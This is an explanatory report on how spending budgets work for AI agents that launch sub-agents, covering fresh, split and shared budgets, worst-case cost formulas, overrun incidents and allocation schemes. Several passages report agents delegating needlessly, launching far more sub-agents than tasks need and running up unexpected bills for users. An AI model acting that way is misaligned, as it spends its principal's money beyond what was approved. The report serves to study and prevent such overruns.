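# Budgets for AI agents that spawn sub-agents

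## How agents launch sub-agents, and what a budget limits

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task in repeated steps. At each step, the model reads what has happened so far and requests an action, such as a web search or a file change. Ordinary software, called the harness, carries out the action and returns the result. Many agents can also launch other agents. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about these tools, noted in March that coding agents now widely support this.

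A budget limits how much of a resource an agent may use. The resource is usually money or tokens, the short pieces of text that providers charge for when a model reads or writes. When an agent launches sub-agents, someone has to decide whether its budget covers them too.

In this report, the principal is the person or organisation for whom the agents act and whose money they use. The orchestrator is the agent that plans the task, breaks it into parts and launches other agents to do them. When one agent launches another, the first is the parent and the second is the sub-agent. The orchestrator and all the sub-agents below it make up the agent tree.

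### From one task to ten agents

A user might give an orchestrator $120 to organise a team event. The orchestrator receives the request as text, along with its standing instructions and a set of tools. Some of these tools are only for managing other agents. In OpenAI's service for developers, for example, the harness supplies tools to create, message, wait for and interrupt sub-agents.

The orchestrator first divides the job into venue, catering and travel, then launches a sub-agent for each. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well models orchestrate sub-agents, describes each launch as a choice of four things: a role, a language model to play it, the tools it may use, and a prompt with its instructions. The catering sub-agent might run on a cheaper model, with web search, a booking tool, and a prompt that gives the date, the headcount and the number of vegetarians.

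In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents on its Claude models, a sub-agent normally starts without the parent's conversation and receives only the prompt from the parent. (The exception is a "fork", which copies the conversation so far.) If the orchestrator leaves the $120 limit out of the prompt, the catering sub-agent can't learn about it from the parent.

Each sub-agent now works through its own steps, and it may decide that its part is also worth dividing. In the example all three do, and each launches two more:

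```
orchestrator
├── venue
│   ├── room search
│   └── hire terms
├── catering
│   ├── menus
│   └── dietary needs
└── travel
    ├── trains
    └── local transport
```

The tree has ten agents. The orchestrator launches three sub-agents, so its fan-out is three. The venue, catering and travel agents each have a fan-out of two. The tree has a depth of two because there are two levels of sub-agents below the orchestrator.

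Each sub-agent's final message is its report to its parent. The searches and failed attempts behind the report stay in the sub-agent's own conversation. The orchestrator then checks that the three reports are compatible, for example that the caterer delivers to the venue and the train arrives before lunch, and writes a single plan for the user.

Most earlier multi-agent systems had a fixed set of agents that a developer designed in advance. In the newer kind, as Gao and colleagues define it, the orchestrator creates its sub-agents during the run. The user in the example therefore approved $120 before anyone, including the orchestrator, knew that ten agents would work on the event.

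### Why developers use sub-agents

One reason agents launch sub-agents is that a model can handle only a limited amount of text well. OpenAI's guide *Subagents* describes how useful information gets buried under logs and search results, and how performance degrades as a conversation fills with less relevant detail. A sub-agent keeps that clutter in a separate conversation and returns a summary.

Some experimental evidence suggests that starting with an empty conversation helps. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) took programs that a single agent had been building for 8 to 12 hours and continued the work in two ways. One agent resumed its old conversation, while the other started a new conversation every three hours with access to the existing code. Across three programming tasks and two models, the fresh starts were ahead over the first hour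 in all six comparisons, but finished clearly ahead in only one. Neither method used sub-agents, so a single agent can also get much of this benefit by restarting its conversation occasionally.

Agents also launch sub-agents to save time. Independent jobs that run in parallel take only as long as the slowest one, so the train search need not wait for the venue search to end. The time saved depends on how cleanly the task divides. In the same study, agents wrote Python libraries whose parts the tests checked separately. After five minutes, the runs with sub-agents passed 47% of the tests, compared with 17% for a single agent. The runs with sub-agents had no such early lead on programs that the tests could only run as a whole.

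Developers also want sub-agents that specialize. A sub-agent can have its own instructions and a shorter list of tools. For example, a reviewer that can only read files can't change one by accident. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose early versions gave sub-agents the same tools as the main agent, and the sub-agents came into conflict with the main agent over the same to-do list.

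Sub-agents add to the cost of a run because each one makes its own calls to a model. Lyu and colleagues found that, on randomly drawn programming tasks, sub-agents raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, but the runs cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. An agent working alone with the same budget did as well or better. The gains from sub-agents were larger on hard tasks in one of the two benchmarks, so the extra spending is sometimes worth it.

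### The model often chooses how many to launch

In Anthropic's toolkit, Claude decides on its own when to launch sub-agents and how many, and the sub-agents can launch more. OpenAI has been more restrictive. According to its earlier guide, Codex, its coding agent, would use sub-agents only on explicit request. According to newer documentation, Codex can also follow a project's written instructions to delegate, and a setting called Ultra allows ChatGPT to delegate without a request.

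Agents can launch many sub-agents even when delegation is optional. Lyu and colleagues added a sentence to the task inviting the agent to use sub-agents "when useful; you decide how many to start". The main agent launched sub-agents in every run, with a median of 7 to 10 depending on the benchmark and the sub-agents' model.

Models differ widely in how often they launch sub-agents for tasks that don't need them. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on office-style tasks, including 77 that annotators thought the main agent could handle efficiently alone. GPT-5.6 Sol launched sub-agents on 93.5% of those 77 tasks and Kimi-K3 on 16.8%. The labels are human judgements about what a task needs. Kimi-K3 also failed to delegate on half of the tasks where the annotators thought it should. GPT-5.6 Sol gained little from its extra delegation, since on the tasks it delegated,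 it succeeded less often than it did working alone.

How a developer describes the available sub-agents also affects how often a model delegates. When Ding and colleagues offered one DeepSeek model a few general-purpose sub-agents, it delegated needlessly on 9% of the 77 tasks. When they offered specialists, such as a financial analyst and a report builder, that rose to 57%. So a developer who adds sub-agents after testing a budget has, in effect, a new system to test.

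The trees can also get much larger than ten agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists a maximum of 100 sub-agents for Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI trained to orchestrate, and 300 for its successor, K2.6. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models. In one standard configuration, Anthropic's coding tool instructs Opus 5 not to launch sub-agents unless asked. Anthropic says such instructions only steer the model, and advises developers to set enforced limits as well.

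### What a budget can count

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes an engineering team that deployed four research agents in late 2025 without setting any limits. Two of the agents got stuck in a loop, asking each other for clarification. The loop ran for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000.

Almost any measurable quantity could have stopped it, and systems in use count several.

| What the budget counts | Example of a limit | What the limit leaves open |
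|---|---|---|
| Dollars | $5 of outside costs (Ye and Tan) | Spending that the meter does not cover |
| Tokens | 100,000 (Ye and Tan) | The price of each token |
| Tool calls | 50 calls, or 6 web searches (Ye and Tan) | The price of each call |
| Steps | 100 per agent (Ding and colleagues) | How much text the model handles in a step |
| Working time | 7,200 seconds per agent (Ding and colleagues) | How fast the agent spends |
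| Number of agents | 6 sub-agents at once (OpenAI's default) | How much each agent spends |

Only the first row limits money directly, and the others limit it only loosely. For example, at the prices in Lyu and colleagues' study, a million output tokens cost $20 from GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.20 from the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, so the same token budget can lead to very different bills depending on which model the orchestrator picks.

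A time limit is also a poor substitute for a spending limit, because agents running in parallel spend money at the same time. In the Python library tasks, runs with sub-agents took 19 minutes and cost $11.56 on average, while single-agent runs took 27 minutes and cost $3.02. Under a 30-minute limit, the average run with sub-agents would have used less of its allowance despite costing nearly four times as much.

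A limit on the number of agents can cap either how many run at once or how many are launched in total. OpenAI's default of six caps how many sub-agents run at once. When one finishes, another can take its place, so an orchestrator could launch dozens over a long task without exceeding the limit. A cap on total launches would work like a true budget, because each launch would reduce the number remaining.

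### Budgets run out, permissions do not

A permission lets an agent use a tool or take a kind of action, and it doesn't run out with use. If the travel sub-agent has permission to search for trains, it can search a hundred times and still have that permission. A budget shrinks as the agent spends it, so a sub-agent with $30 has $10 left after buying a $20 ticket.

Delegating work to another agent usually involves both permissions and a budget. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a task. It lists what a task consumes, such as tokens and fees, separately from the tools and data access the task requires. Ye and Tan make the same distinction in their proposed contracts for agents, where one part lists the agent's skills and another sets how much it may consume. A single rule can also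 combine a permission with a budget. For example, "The researcher may search the web, at most six times" permits searching and sets a budget of six searches.

The difference between a permission and a budget matters most when an agent launches a sub-agent. OpenAI's sub-agents inherit the tools the developer has connected and the credentials for them, while the parent and every other sub-agent keep their own access. A parent can also pass on less than it has. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes delegation that covers only some of the parent's rights, applies only under stated conditions, or extends only a fixed number of levels down. None of these limits reduces the parent's own rights. It is therefore ordinary for software to copy a parent's permissions to each new sub-agent, but if it copies a $120 budget in the same way, each copy creates another $120 of spending power.

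### Two kinds of money

Agents spend the principal's money on model usage, which the provider bills by the token. They may also pay for things on the principal's behalf, such as a train ticket, access to a paid database, or a deposit on a room.

Agents usually make purchases through separate systems. AWS's *Agents that transact* (2026) announced a service that lets a developer connect a digital wallet and set a spending limit for each session. The agent can then pay for online resources on its own as it encounters them. AP2, a protocol for payments by agents, uses two linked records of approval, called mandates, one for what the agent is buying and one for the payment.

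So a sub-agent might use many tokens without reaching a wallet limit, or make a purchase that a cap on model charges doesn't block. Anyone who approves "$120" has to know whether it covers model charges, purchases or both. In the running example it covers both, so if the ten agents run up $15 in model charges, $105 remains for deposits, tickets and other purchases.

### Fresh, split and shared budgets

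When a parent launches a sub-agent, the sub-agent's money can come from three places.

With a split budget, the system gives a sub-agent an allowance and deducts it from the parent's budget. The orchestrator might give $30 each to the venue, catering and travel sub-agents and keep $30 for itself.

A shared budget is a single balance that every agent in the tree spends from. If the venue sub-agent pays a $70 deposit, that leaves $50 for the other agents, including the orchestrator.

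A fresh budget is an allowance that a sub-agent receives without any deduction from its parent's. Ding and colleagues' test system gave every main agent and every sub-agent its own 100 steps and 7,200 seconds. The terminal coding agent described earlier gives its sub-agents "their own iteration budgets" to keep any of them from running indefinitely. Fresh budgets limit each agent without capping the total for the tree, so ten agents with a fresh $120 each could spend $1,200 between them.

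## How fresh budgets multiply what a task can spend

When each agent gets a fresh budget, the total a task can spend depends on the number of agents, which grows quickly with the tree's fan-out and depth. Fresh budgets can look safe when agents are checked one at a time, because each has stayed within its limit.

### The worst case

Let c be the limit on each agent, b the fan-out and d the depth. The orchestrator launches b sub-agents. If each of them launches b more, the second level has b² agents, the third has b³, and the lowest has b^d. The most the tree can spend is therefore:

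```
c × (1 + b + b² + ... + b^d)
```

The sum in brackets is the number of agents in the tree. When b is greater than 1, it equals (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1).

The formula assumes that every agent above the lowest level launches the same number of sub-agents. In the team-event tree, the top agent launches three and each of those launches two, so it's easier to count the agents. There are 1 + 3 + 6 = 10, and ten budgets of $120 come to $1,200.

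Here are the worst cases for some even trees, again with $120 per agent:

| Fan-out | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $360 | $840 | $1,800 | $7,560 |
| 3 | $480 | $1,560 | $4,800 | $43,680 |
| 5 | $720 | $3,720 | $18,720 | $468,720 |

Even a shallow tree can be expensive. If Kimi K2.6 launched its maximum of 300 sub-agents directly, and every agent, including the parent, had a $120 budget, the total could reach $36,120.

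In a tree with a large fan-out, most of the agents are on the lowest level. With a fan-out of five and a depth of five, that level has 3,125 of the 3,906 agents. Removing it cuts the worst case from $468,720 to $93,720, while halving every agent's limit only cuts it to $234,360. A developer who can change only one setting will usually gain more by reducing the depth.

Budgets for things other than money multiply in the same way. Under the limits in Ding and colleagues' tests, ten agents could together take 1,000 steps and use 20 hours of working time.

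### Smaller allowances

An orchestrator might give each sub-agent only a share of its budget. Say it has $120 and gives $40 each to a venue agent, a catering agent and a travel agent, and each of those gives $20 to each of its two sub-agents. The allowances on each level add up to $120, so if the software never deducts them from the parents' budgets, the three levels can spend $360 in total. In general, a tree divided this way can spend d + 1 times the original budget, where d is the number of levels below the orchestrator.

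Another option is to set each agent's limit low enough that even the worst case fits the budget. Ten agents with $12 each can't spend more than $120. But the orchestrator decides during the run how many agents to launch, so the user would have to plan for the largest tree the system allows. If that tree has 3,906 agents, each one gets about three cents, and the travel agent couldn't buy a train ticket even in a run that launched only ten agents.

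### How close real runs come

The formula gives a maximum, and most runs should cost much less. Vaughan (2026), in *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI*, estimates that token use grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents running, so a parent with eight sub-agents would use about nine times as many tokens as a single agent. In Lyu and colleagues' study, runs with a typical 7 to 10 sub-agents cost only 2.6 to 3.8 times as much as a single agent. One likely reason is that sub-agents do some of the work that a single agent would have to do itself.

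Spending reaches the maximum only if every agent uses up its allowance. That is unlikely if agents get stuck independently, but a single fault can affect many agents at once. For example, if a booking site stops responding, every sub-agent that needs it may keep retrying until its money runs out. The maximum is therefore the right figure for working out how much a principal could lose, though it is a poor estimate of an ordinary bill.

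### Where fresh budgets come from

A developer can create fresh budgets by accident, by attaching a limit to something that each sub-agent gets separately.

For example, Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* describes a setting called `maxTurns`, which caps the number of turns an agent takes. A developer can set it in the definition of a type of sub-agent. If the developer sets it to 20 for a "researcher" and Claude launches six, they can take 120 turns in total.

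Payment systems can have the same problem. The per-session spending limit in the AWS service described earlier covers the whole task if all the agents pay through one session. If the harness opens a new session for each sub-agent, each session has its own limit.

Restarts can multiply a budget too, if the counter goes back to zero when an agent starts again, which a later section covers.

### Limits on depth and fan-out

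Many systems limit the size of the tree. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, has three such limits, and OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives their default values:

- Sub-agents can nest to a depth of five.
- Each agent can have at most five active children.
- At most eight sub-agents can run at once across the whole system.

OpenClaw enforces the depth limit by giving the tool for launching sub-agents only to agents that haven't reached the maximum depth.

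The first two limits allow a very large tree. The main agent can have five children, each of those can have five more, and so on for five levels:

```
1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,906 living agents
```

If each of these agents had a fresh budget of $1, together they could spend $3,906. OpenClaw also lets users raise the limit on active children to 20 per agent, which would permit about 3.4 million agents at the same depth.

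Only eight sub-agents can run at once, which makes the full tree of 3,906 agents much less likely in practice. If each sub-agent needed 15 minutes of running time, the whole tree would take about five days. Someone might notice the spending before then, though the loop that Ye and Tan describe ran for eleven days. The limit slows the spending but does not reduce the permitted total.

OpenClaw's guide doesn't mention a spending limit alongside these three. It presents the limit on active children as a way to prevent "runaway fan-out from a single orchestrator". That limit restricts how many children are active at once, but an orchestrator can still launch many children one after another.

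### Sub-agents launched one after another

Suppose the orchestrator in the running example may have only one sub-agent at a time, and that sub-agent may not launch any others. This is the smallest tree that involves any delegation. The orchestrator launches a travel agent, which spends its $120 on the wrong tickets and finishes. The orchestrator then launches a second travel agent with a fresh $120, then a third. After nine travel agents, the total can reach $1,200 if the orchestrator has also spent its own budget. That's as much as the ten-agent tree could spend, even though no more than two agents were ever running at once.

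None of OpenClaw's three limits prevents this. The depth never exceeds one, the orchestrator never has more than one active child, and only one sub-agent runs at a time. The worst-case formula doesn't apply either, because it counts each place in the tree once, and here nine agents have occupied the same place.

The number of sub-agents launched can far exceed the limit on how many run at once. *Codex CLI Subagent Gotchas* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a user's log with 62 entries for launching a sub-agent and only 15 for closing one, when Codex allowed six to run at once. The user had reported that sub-agents were getting stuck waiting for instructions, so some of the 62 may have done little or no work, and the number of launches doesn't measure spending.

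A time limit on each agent doesn't cap what the whole task can spend, because every new agent gets a fresh budget of time. OpenClaw's sample configuration stops each sub-agent after 900 seconds, but a replacement gets another 900. With eight running at once, that allows 768 sub-agents a day even if each uses its full time, and more if they finish early.

Two changes would produce a real ceiling. The first is to limit the total number of launches. If the system can launch at most L sub-agents during the task, and each agent can spend at most c, the tree can't spend more than c × (1 + L). With nine launches and a limit of $120 per agent, the ceiling is again $1,200, but now the user can work it out before the task starts.

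The second is to limit how long the whole task may run, how many agents run at once, and how fast each can spend. For example, eight agents that each spend at most $3 an hour on model charges can't spend more than $240 in ten hours. This works only if the developer knows the maximum rate, which depends on the model each agent uses. It doesn't work for purchases, because an agent can pay a $70 deposit in a second.

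### Limits in Anthropic's toolkit

Anthropic's toolkit lets developers limit how deeply sub-agents nest, how many run at once, and how much the whole query spends. Anthropic warns that earlier releases lack some of these limits or have different defaults, and advises developers to upgrade before relying on the limits. Developers who need a particular depth or concurrency limit can set both explicitly rather than depend on the defaults.

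Anthropic's example turns nesting off, allows five sub-agents at a time and stops the query when its estimated cost reaches $5. If Claude tries to launch a sixth while five are running, the harness refuses and returns "Concurrent subagent limit reached". Claude can launch another once one of the five finishes.

The $5 limit is different because it counts the sub-agents' spending on model calls as well as the main agent's, so replacing a finished sub-agent doesn't add to the budget. Without this limit, the example would have no cap on its total cost, even though only six agents, including the main one, can work at the same time.

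### Khan's catalogue of overruns

The calculations so far cover what systems permit. There is also evidence that agents overspend in practice, but the evidence on how often they do is much weaker.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 110 reports of budget problems from 21 open-source agent projects. Khan classes 63 of them as confirmed overruns, meaning that a user reported unexpected costs and described the symptoms. Another 28 are gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 are requests for budget features, and 5 are borderline.

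Khan selected agent projects on GitHub that had at least 1,000 stars and either offered some kind of budget setting or had a bug report about runaway costs. Khan then searched the projects' bug reports for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. Each of the 110 entries links to the original report and quotes from it.

This method can show that overruns recur, since independent teams ran into them in projects with different designs. But Khan chose projects and reports partly for having budget problems, so the catalogue can't be used to estimate how common overruns are. It also leaves out closed-source products and incidents that nobody reported publicly. Its entries rise from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but Khan doesn't treat this as evidence that overruns are becoming more frequent, since the number of people building agents also grew.

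To check whether the search terms had created the pattern, Khan looked at another 20 popular agent projects without filtering for budget problems. Twelve had reports that met the catalogue's criteria. This makes it less likely that the first sample was a collection of unusual projects, though only one person classified the reports. The result still doesn't show how often budget problems occur, because a project with thousands of users and a single complaint counts the same as one whose users overspend every day.

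Users mostly reported losses far below the sums in the worst-case table. The largest was about $2,150, which one person spent unintentionally. Another user spent $235 in four days on a loop in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Khan found no case in which a project prevented an overrun before any user had paid for it, but a catalogue built from complaints would be unlikely to include one.

### How reliable the categories are

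A second person classified the reports without seeing Khan's labels. Khan measured their agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The result was 0.837, which is high.

However, that figure doesn't directly support the count of 63, because the raters sorted reports into fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, comments by maintainers and feature requests, and Khan grouped the entries separately to count confirmed overruns. The raters had the most trouble telling feature requests from unfixed bugs, since a user who asks "Can we control X?" may be proposing an improvement or complaining about a bill. Someone who drew that line differently could count somewhat more or fewer than 63 overruns.

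Khan also sorted the 110 entries into eight groups by cause. The largest group, retry loops, has 27 entries. Delegation fan-out has 11, from six frameworks. Agreement on these groups was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.44, so the count of 11 is rough.

The name of that group suggests that it records the multiplication described above, but Khan describes something slightly different: a budget check that works for one agent and fails when several run at once. Suppose the venue and catering agents share a balance of $20. Both check it at the same moment, and each sees enough for a $15 purchase. Together they spend $30. The fault here is in how the software checks a shared balance, and it can happen without any fresh budgets. (Khan also tested ways to prevent it, which a later section covers.)

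Another of Khan's groups may be closer to the problem of fresh budgets. In its 12 entries, also from six frameworks, the framework had no proper budget for total spending or had one that stopped working without anyone noticing. A developer using such a framework might be able to limit each agent without a built-in way to limit the whole tree. But a missing total budget can also hurt a user with a single agent, so the catalogue doesn't show how many overruns fresh budgets caused.

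### Fan-out incidents in Codex

In June 2026, a Codex user reported that parallel agents doing simple review tasks had used up a weekly token allowance within hours. Vaughan summarizes the bug report in *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation*. The user's log showed 632 concurrent session entries within one second, and Codex had created 248 sessions over two days. The user put consumption at 20 to 50 times normal.

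The 632 entries probably don't represent 632 agents, because that would be far more than the number of sessions created in the two days. The estimate of 20 to 50 times is a better guide to token use, though it is one user's uncontrolled comparison. If each agent used tokens at the usual rate, it would correspond to roughly 20 to 50 agents working at once. A single session with Codex's default of six sub-agents would have only seven agents, including the orchestrator. So several sessions may have been running together, or something other than the number of agents may have contributed to the increase.

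Vaughan attributes the incident to a setting that lets Codex delegate without being asked. Other faults that OpenAI found in Codex that month may also have contributed. Huxiu's *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports that users noticed in late June that their allowances were shrinking even when they weren't doing anything, and that a single message sometimes used up the whole allowance. On 30 June, OpenAI blamed a combination of problems. Codex was reviewing code automatically too often, splitting tasks incorrectly and launching extra sub-tasks, repeating failed work in the background, and misreporting usage. OpenAI reversed the changes responsible and reset users' allowances twice within 48 hours.

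OpenAI's findings support the idea that faulty task-splitting can waste a user's allowance. They also leave it unclear how much of the increase in the bug report came from the number of agents, since retries and reporting errors could have inflated the same figure. The weekly allowance limited the damage because it applied to the user's account rather than to each agent, so launching more agents used it up faster but didn't make it larger.

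*One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, by a developer writing as rulestack, describes another case, in which a single prompt kept Claude Code working for 23 hours. Of the 3.57 billion tokens, 22 long-lived agents used 2.34 billion, or about 106 million each. A limit on the number of agents would have to be very low to prevent a total like that, because each agent can keep using tokens for as long as it runs.

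## Splitting a parent's budget among its sub-agents

Splitting the budget can keep the whole tree within the orchestrator's $120, however many agents the tree has. Choosing the amounts is harder, because a sub-agent that needs more money can't use what another holds but doesn't need.

### The conservation rule

Under the conservation rule, a parent's own spending plus the allowances it gives its children may never exceed its budget:

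```
own(A) + B(child 1) + B(child 2) + ... ≤ B(A)
```

B(A) is the budget of agent A, and own(A) is what A itself spends. The rule applies to each resource separately, so a launch that fits the parent's dollar budget may still exceed its token budget.

The first term is easy to forget. When an orchestrator issues contracts to its workers, Ye and Tan require only that the workers' allowances add up to no more than the orchestrator's budget. Suppose the orchestrator gives $40 each to three sub-agents and then spends $15 on its own model calls. The allowances add up to $120, but the tree can spend $135. If parents at every level do the same, each level can spend the full $120, which is how the three-level tree in the previous section reached $360. (Ye and Tan also state that total consumption must stay within the system's budget, but their rule for individual contracts doesn't guarantee it.)

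In *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026) show where the weaker rule fails. They first try it in their proof and get a bound of the parent's budget plus the parent's own spending, which is too high. Adding the missing term completes the proof.

Let total(A) be everything that A and all the agents below it spend. The proof that total(A) never exceeds B(A) starts at the bottom of the tree and works upwards.

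1. An agent with no children spends only own(A), and the rule keeps that within B(A).
2. Now take a parent whose children all satisfy the claim. Its total is own(A) plus its children's totals. Each child's total is at most that child's allowance, so total(A) is at most own(A) plus the allowances, and the rule keeps that sum within B(A).

Step 1 covers the lowest agents, and step 2 then covers each level above them, up to the orchestrator. The whole tree therefore spends at most the orchestrator's budget.

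The sum has to include children that have finished. Otherwise the orchestrator could launch nine travel agents one after another, as in the previous section, and give each the same money. If a finished child has money left, the system can return it and count only what the child and its own sub-agents spent. The proof still works because it uses only the child's actual total.

### What the proof assumes

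Talluri and colleagues assume that every tool call has a fixed cost, every search of the code ends within a fixed depth, and an agent has finitely many actions to choose from at each step. The first assumption is the hardest to meet, since nobody knows how many tokens a model will write until it has written them. When costs vary, they claim only that average spending stays within the budget and that the probability of a large overrun has an upper limit, which isn't enough for a principal with exactly $120.

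They also rely on a meter that keeps each agent within its own limit. Before each step, their software checks whether the agent has reached a limit. That works for counting steps, because each step adds exactly one to the count, but it doesn't work for tokens. An agent that has used 99,000 of its 100,000 tokens passes the check, and if the next step uses 6,000 tokens, it ends at 105,000. To make the bound hold, the software has to reserve the most tokens a step could use before starting that step, which a later section covers.

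The proof also requires that every launch go through the budget check and that the system charge every cost to some agent. An agent that can start another program with its own account key can escape the limit. If the system meters model calls but not purchases, the proof doesn't cover the $70 deposit on a room.

The rule also works only for resources that add up. Three agents that each work for ten minutes use thirty minutes of working time, but if they run in parallel, they finish in ten, so adding up their times would make a deadline look harder to meet than it is.

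### Checking a plan before it runs

If the developer knows the whole tree in advance, software can check the rule before any model runs. It visits each agent once, adds up the children's allowances and compares the sum with the parent's budget. Talluri and colleagues do this for six resources and reject a plan that fails the check for any of them. The computation grows in proportion to the number of agents and links between them, so it is negligible next to a single model call.

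Their worked example has an orchestrator and three sub-agents:

| | Steps | Tool calls | Tokens | Seconds | Retries | Handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sub-agent | 15 | 50 | 100,000 | 120 | 2 | 1 |
| Second sub-agent | 5 | 15 | 10,000 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Third sub-agent | 10 | 35 | 50,000 | 60 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 30 | 100 | 160,000 | 210 | 5 | 2 |
| Orchestrator's budget | 30 | 100 | 500,000 | 300 | 5 | 3 |

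The plan passes if the check only adds up the sub-agents' allowances. But those allowances take up all 30 steps and all 100 tool calls, so under the full rule the orchestrator can't take any steps itself. Nobody knows before a run how much a parent will use, so a useful check has to reserve a fixed amount for the parent and then enforce that amount as its limit.

When an orchestrator creates its sub-agents during the run, the system has no complete tree to check in advance. It can instead check each launch and refuse any allowance larger than the parent's remaining balance, which caps the total just as well. With an advance check, though, the user learns that the plan leaves no money for train tickets before the orchestrator has spent $100 on the rest of it.

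### Three ways to divide the money

Ye and Tan describe three ways to divide a parent's budget among its sub-agents. In all three, the parent first holds back a reserve, typically 10 to 15% of the budget, for coordination and unexpected costs.

```
equal:         (budget − reserve) / number of sub-agents
proportional:  (budget − reserve) × weight / sum of the weights
negotiated:    each sub-agent asks for an amount, and a
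               coordinator decides, with a cap on each request
```

They suggest equal shares when nobody knows how hard the parts are, and proportional shares when someone can estimate it.

In the running example, a 10% reserve is $12, which leaves $108. Equal shares would be $36 each. If the orchestrator expects the venue to cost three times as much as travel, and catering twice as much, it divides the money 3:2:1, into $54, $36 and $18. Each of the three can then do the same with its own two sub-agents:

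```
orchestrator          $120   keeps $12
├── venue              $54   keeps $6
│   ├── room search    $24
│   └── hire terms     $24
├── catering           $36   keeps $4
│   ├── menus          $16
│   └── dietary needs  $16
└── travel             $18   keeps $2
    ├── trains          $8
    └── local transport $8
```

Of the $120 budget, the four parents keep a total of $24 and the six lowest agents get the remaining $96. Reserves take a larger share of the budget as the tree gets deeper. With a 10% reserve at each of five levels of delegation, the lowest agents would start with a total of only about $71.

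When a sub-agent finishes, Ye and Tan's method returns its unspent money to a common pool, along with the reserve. That money can help pay for another sub-agent that needs more, but only after the first has finished.

### When an estimate is wrong

Suppose the train tickets cost $30. Even if the travel agent takes back everything it gave its own sub-agents, it has only $18. The venue agent has found a room for $35 and is waiting for the owner to confirm, with $19 of its allowance unused. The orchestrator has spent $3 of its reserve, so it can cover only $9 of the $12 shortfall. If catering uses its full $36, the whole event costs $104, which is within the $120 budget. But nobody can buy the train tickets until the venue agent finishes or gives some of its money back.

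Asking the sub-agents what they need may not prevent this, because agents are poor at predicting how much they will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran five models on tasks such as fixing software, answering questions by searching and managing a warehouse. They then replayed each run one step at a time and asked the same model to give a range for how much more it would need, or to say that the task had become impossible. In all twenty combinations of model and task type, the models guessed too low more often than too high. In the best combination, the range contained the true figure about half the time.

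Ye and Tan cap requests to prevent the opposite error, sub-agents claiming too much. The models in BAGEN weren't competing for money and so had no reason to inflate their estimates; agents in a real negotiation might behave differently. But a coordinator that grants whatever sub-agents ask for should expect some to run out of budget. Past spending may be a better guide. In the warehouse task, projecting from the spending so far often predicted the remaining cost about as well as the model did.

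An orchestrator could also free up some of its budget by stopping a sub-agent that is going to fail. Lin and colleagues found that in failed runs, models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Even so, stopping whenever the model rated the task impossible saved 28 to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but reduced the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

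### Loans that return to the parent

A parent can treat an allowance as a loan. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon in which parents lend their children "fuel", counted in model calls. A parent with 100 calls that lends 40 has 60 left, so it can't lend another 70. When the child retires, its loan returns to the parent. Retiring an agent also retires everything below it, starting with the deepest agents. No agent can edit its own balance, because the balance is stored where the agent can't write.

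To keep total use within its budget, a parent can take back only the unspent part of a loan. Suppose a child uses 30 of its 40 calls and then stops running. If the parent got back all 40 instead of 10, it could lend them again to a replacement, with the same result as in the example of the nine travel agents.

Eisenach and colleagues wrote L3M in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about the program. Their budget theorem shows that after a parent makes a batch of loans, the loans plus the parent's remaining fuel don't exceed the parent's limit. The theorem covers only one batch, and they note that a guarantee for a whole run would need a further proof about later loans, returns and updates. Anyone relying on such a system should therefore test what happens to the parent's balance when a child retires after spending part of its loan.

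### A negative allowance

In *Concordat*, a Python library for controlling what agents may do (Sikaroudi, 2026), an agent that hands work to a child agent splits its budget with it. Version 0.0.3 subtracted the child's share from the parent's balance but accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $120 could raise its own balance to $170 by giving a child −$50.

A check that only adds up the balances would miss this, since $170 and −$50 still make $120. But the child can't spend a negative amount, so the tree can spend $170. Version 0.0.4 fixed the bug, and amounts in Concordat now have to be finite and non-negative. It also fixed a fault in which the library ignored a dollar budget that had run out.

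Concordat also doesn't let a child have unlimited use of a resource that is limited for its parent. Without that rule, a parent restricted to ten tool calls could launch a child with no limit on tool calls. The library doesn't know model prices, however, so the developer's application has to report dollar costs, and any costs it doesn't report aren't counted against the budget.

### Estimating what more money would achieve

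Dividing a budget proportionally requires a weight for each part, and estimated difficulty is an imperfect weight because a hard part might gain nothing from extra budget while an easier one might improve a lot. *ZEBRA* (Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) therefore estimates how much each part would gain from more budget and calculates the division from that.

Their main test system writes code in four phases: it makes a plan, breaks the problem into pieces, writes the program and refines it. For each phase, a model estimates how many tokens would reach about half of the phase's potential quality, and how many would reach about 90%. It also estimates how much the phase can contribute at most. The software converts the tokens to dollars and fits a curve that rises quickly and then levels off:

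```
quality(x) = a × (1 − e^(−b·x))
```

Here x is the money spent on the phase, a is the most it can contribute, and b sets how quickly it gets there.

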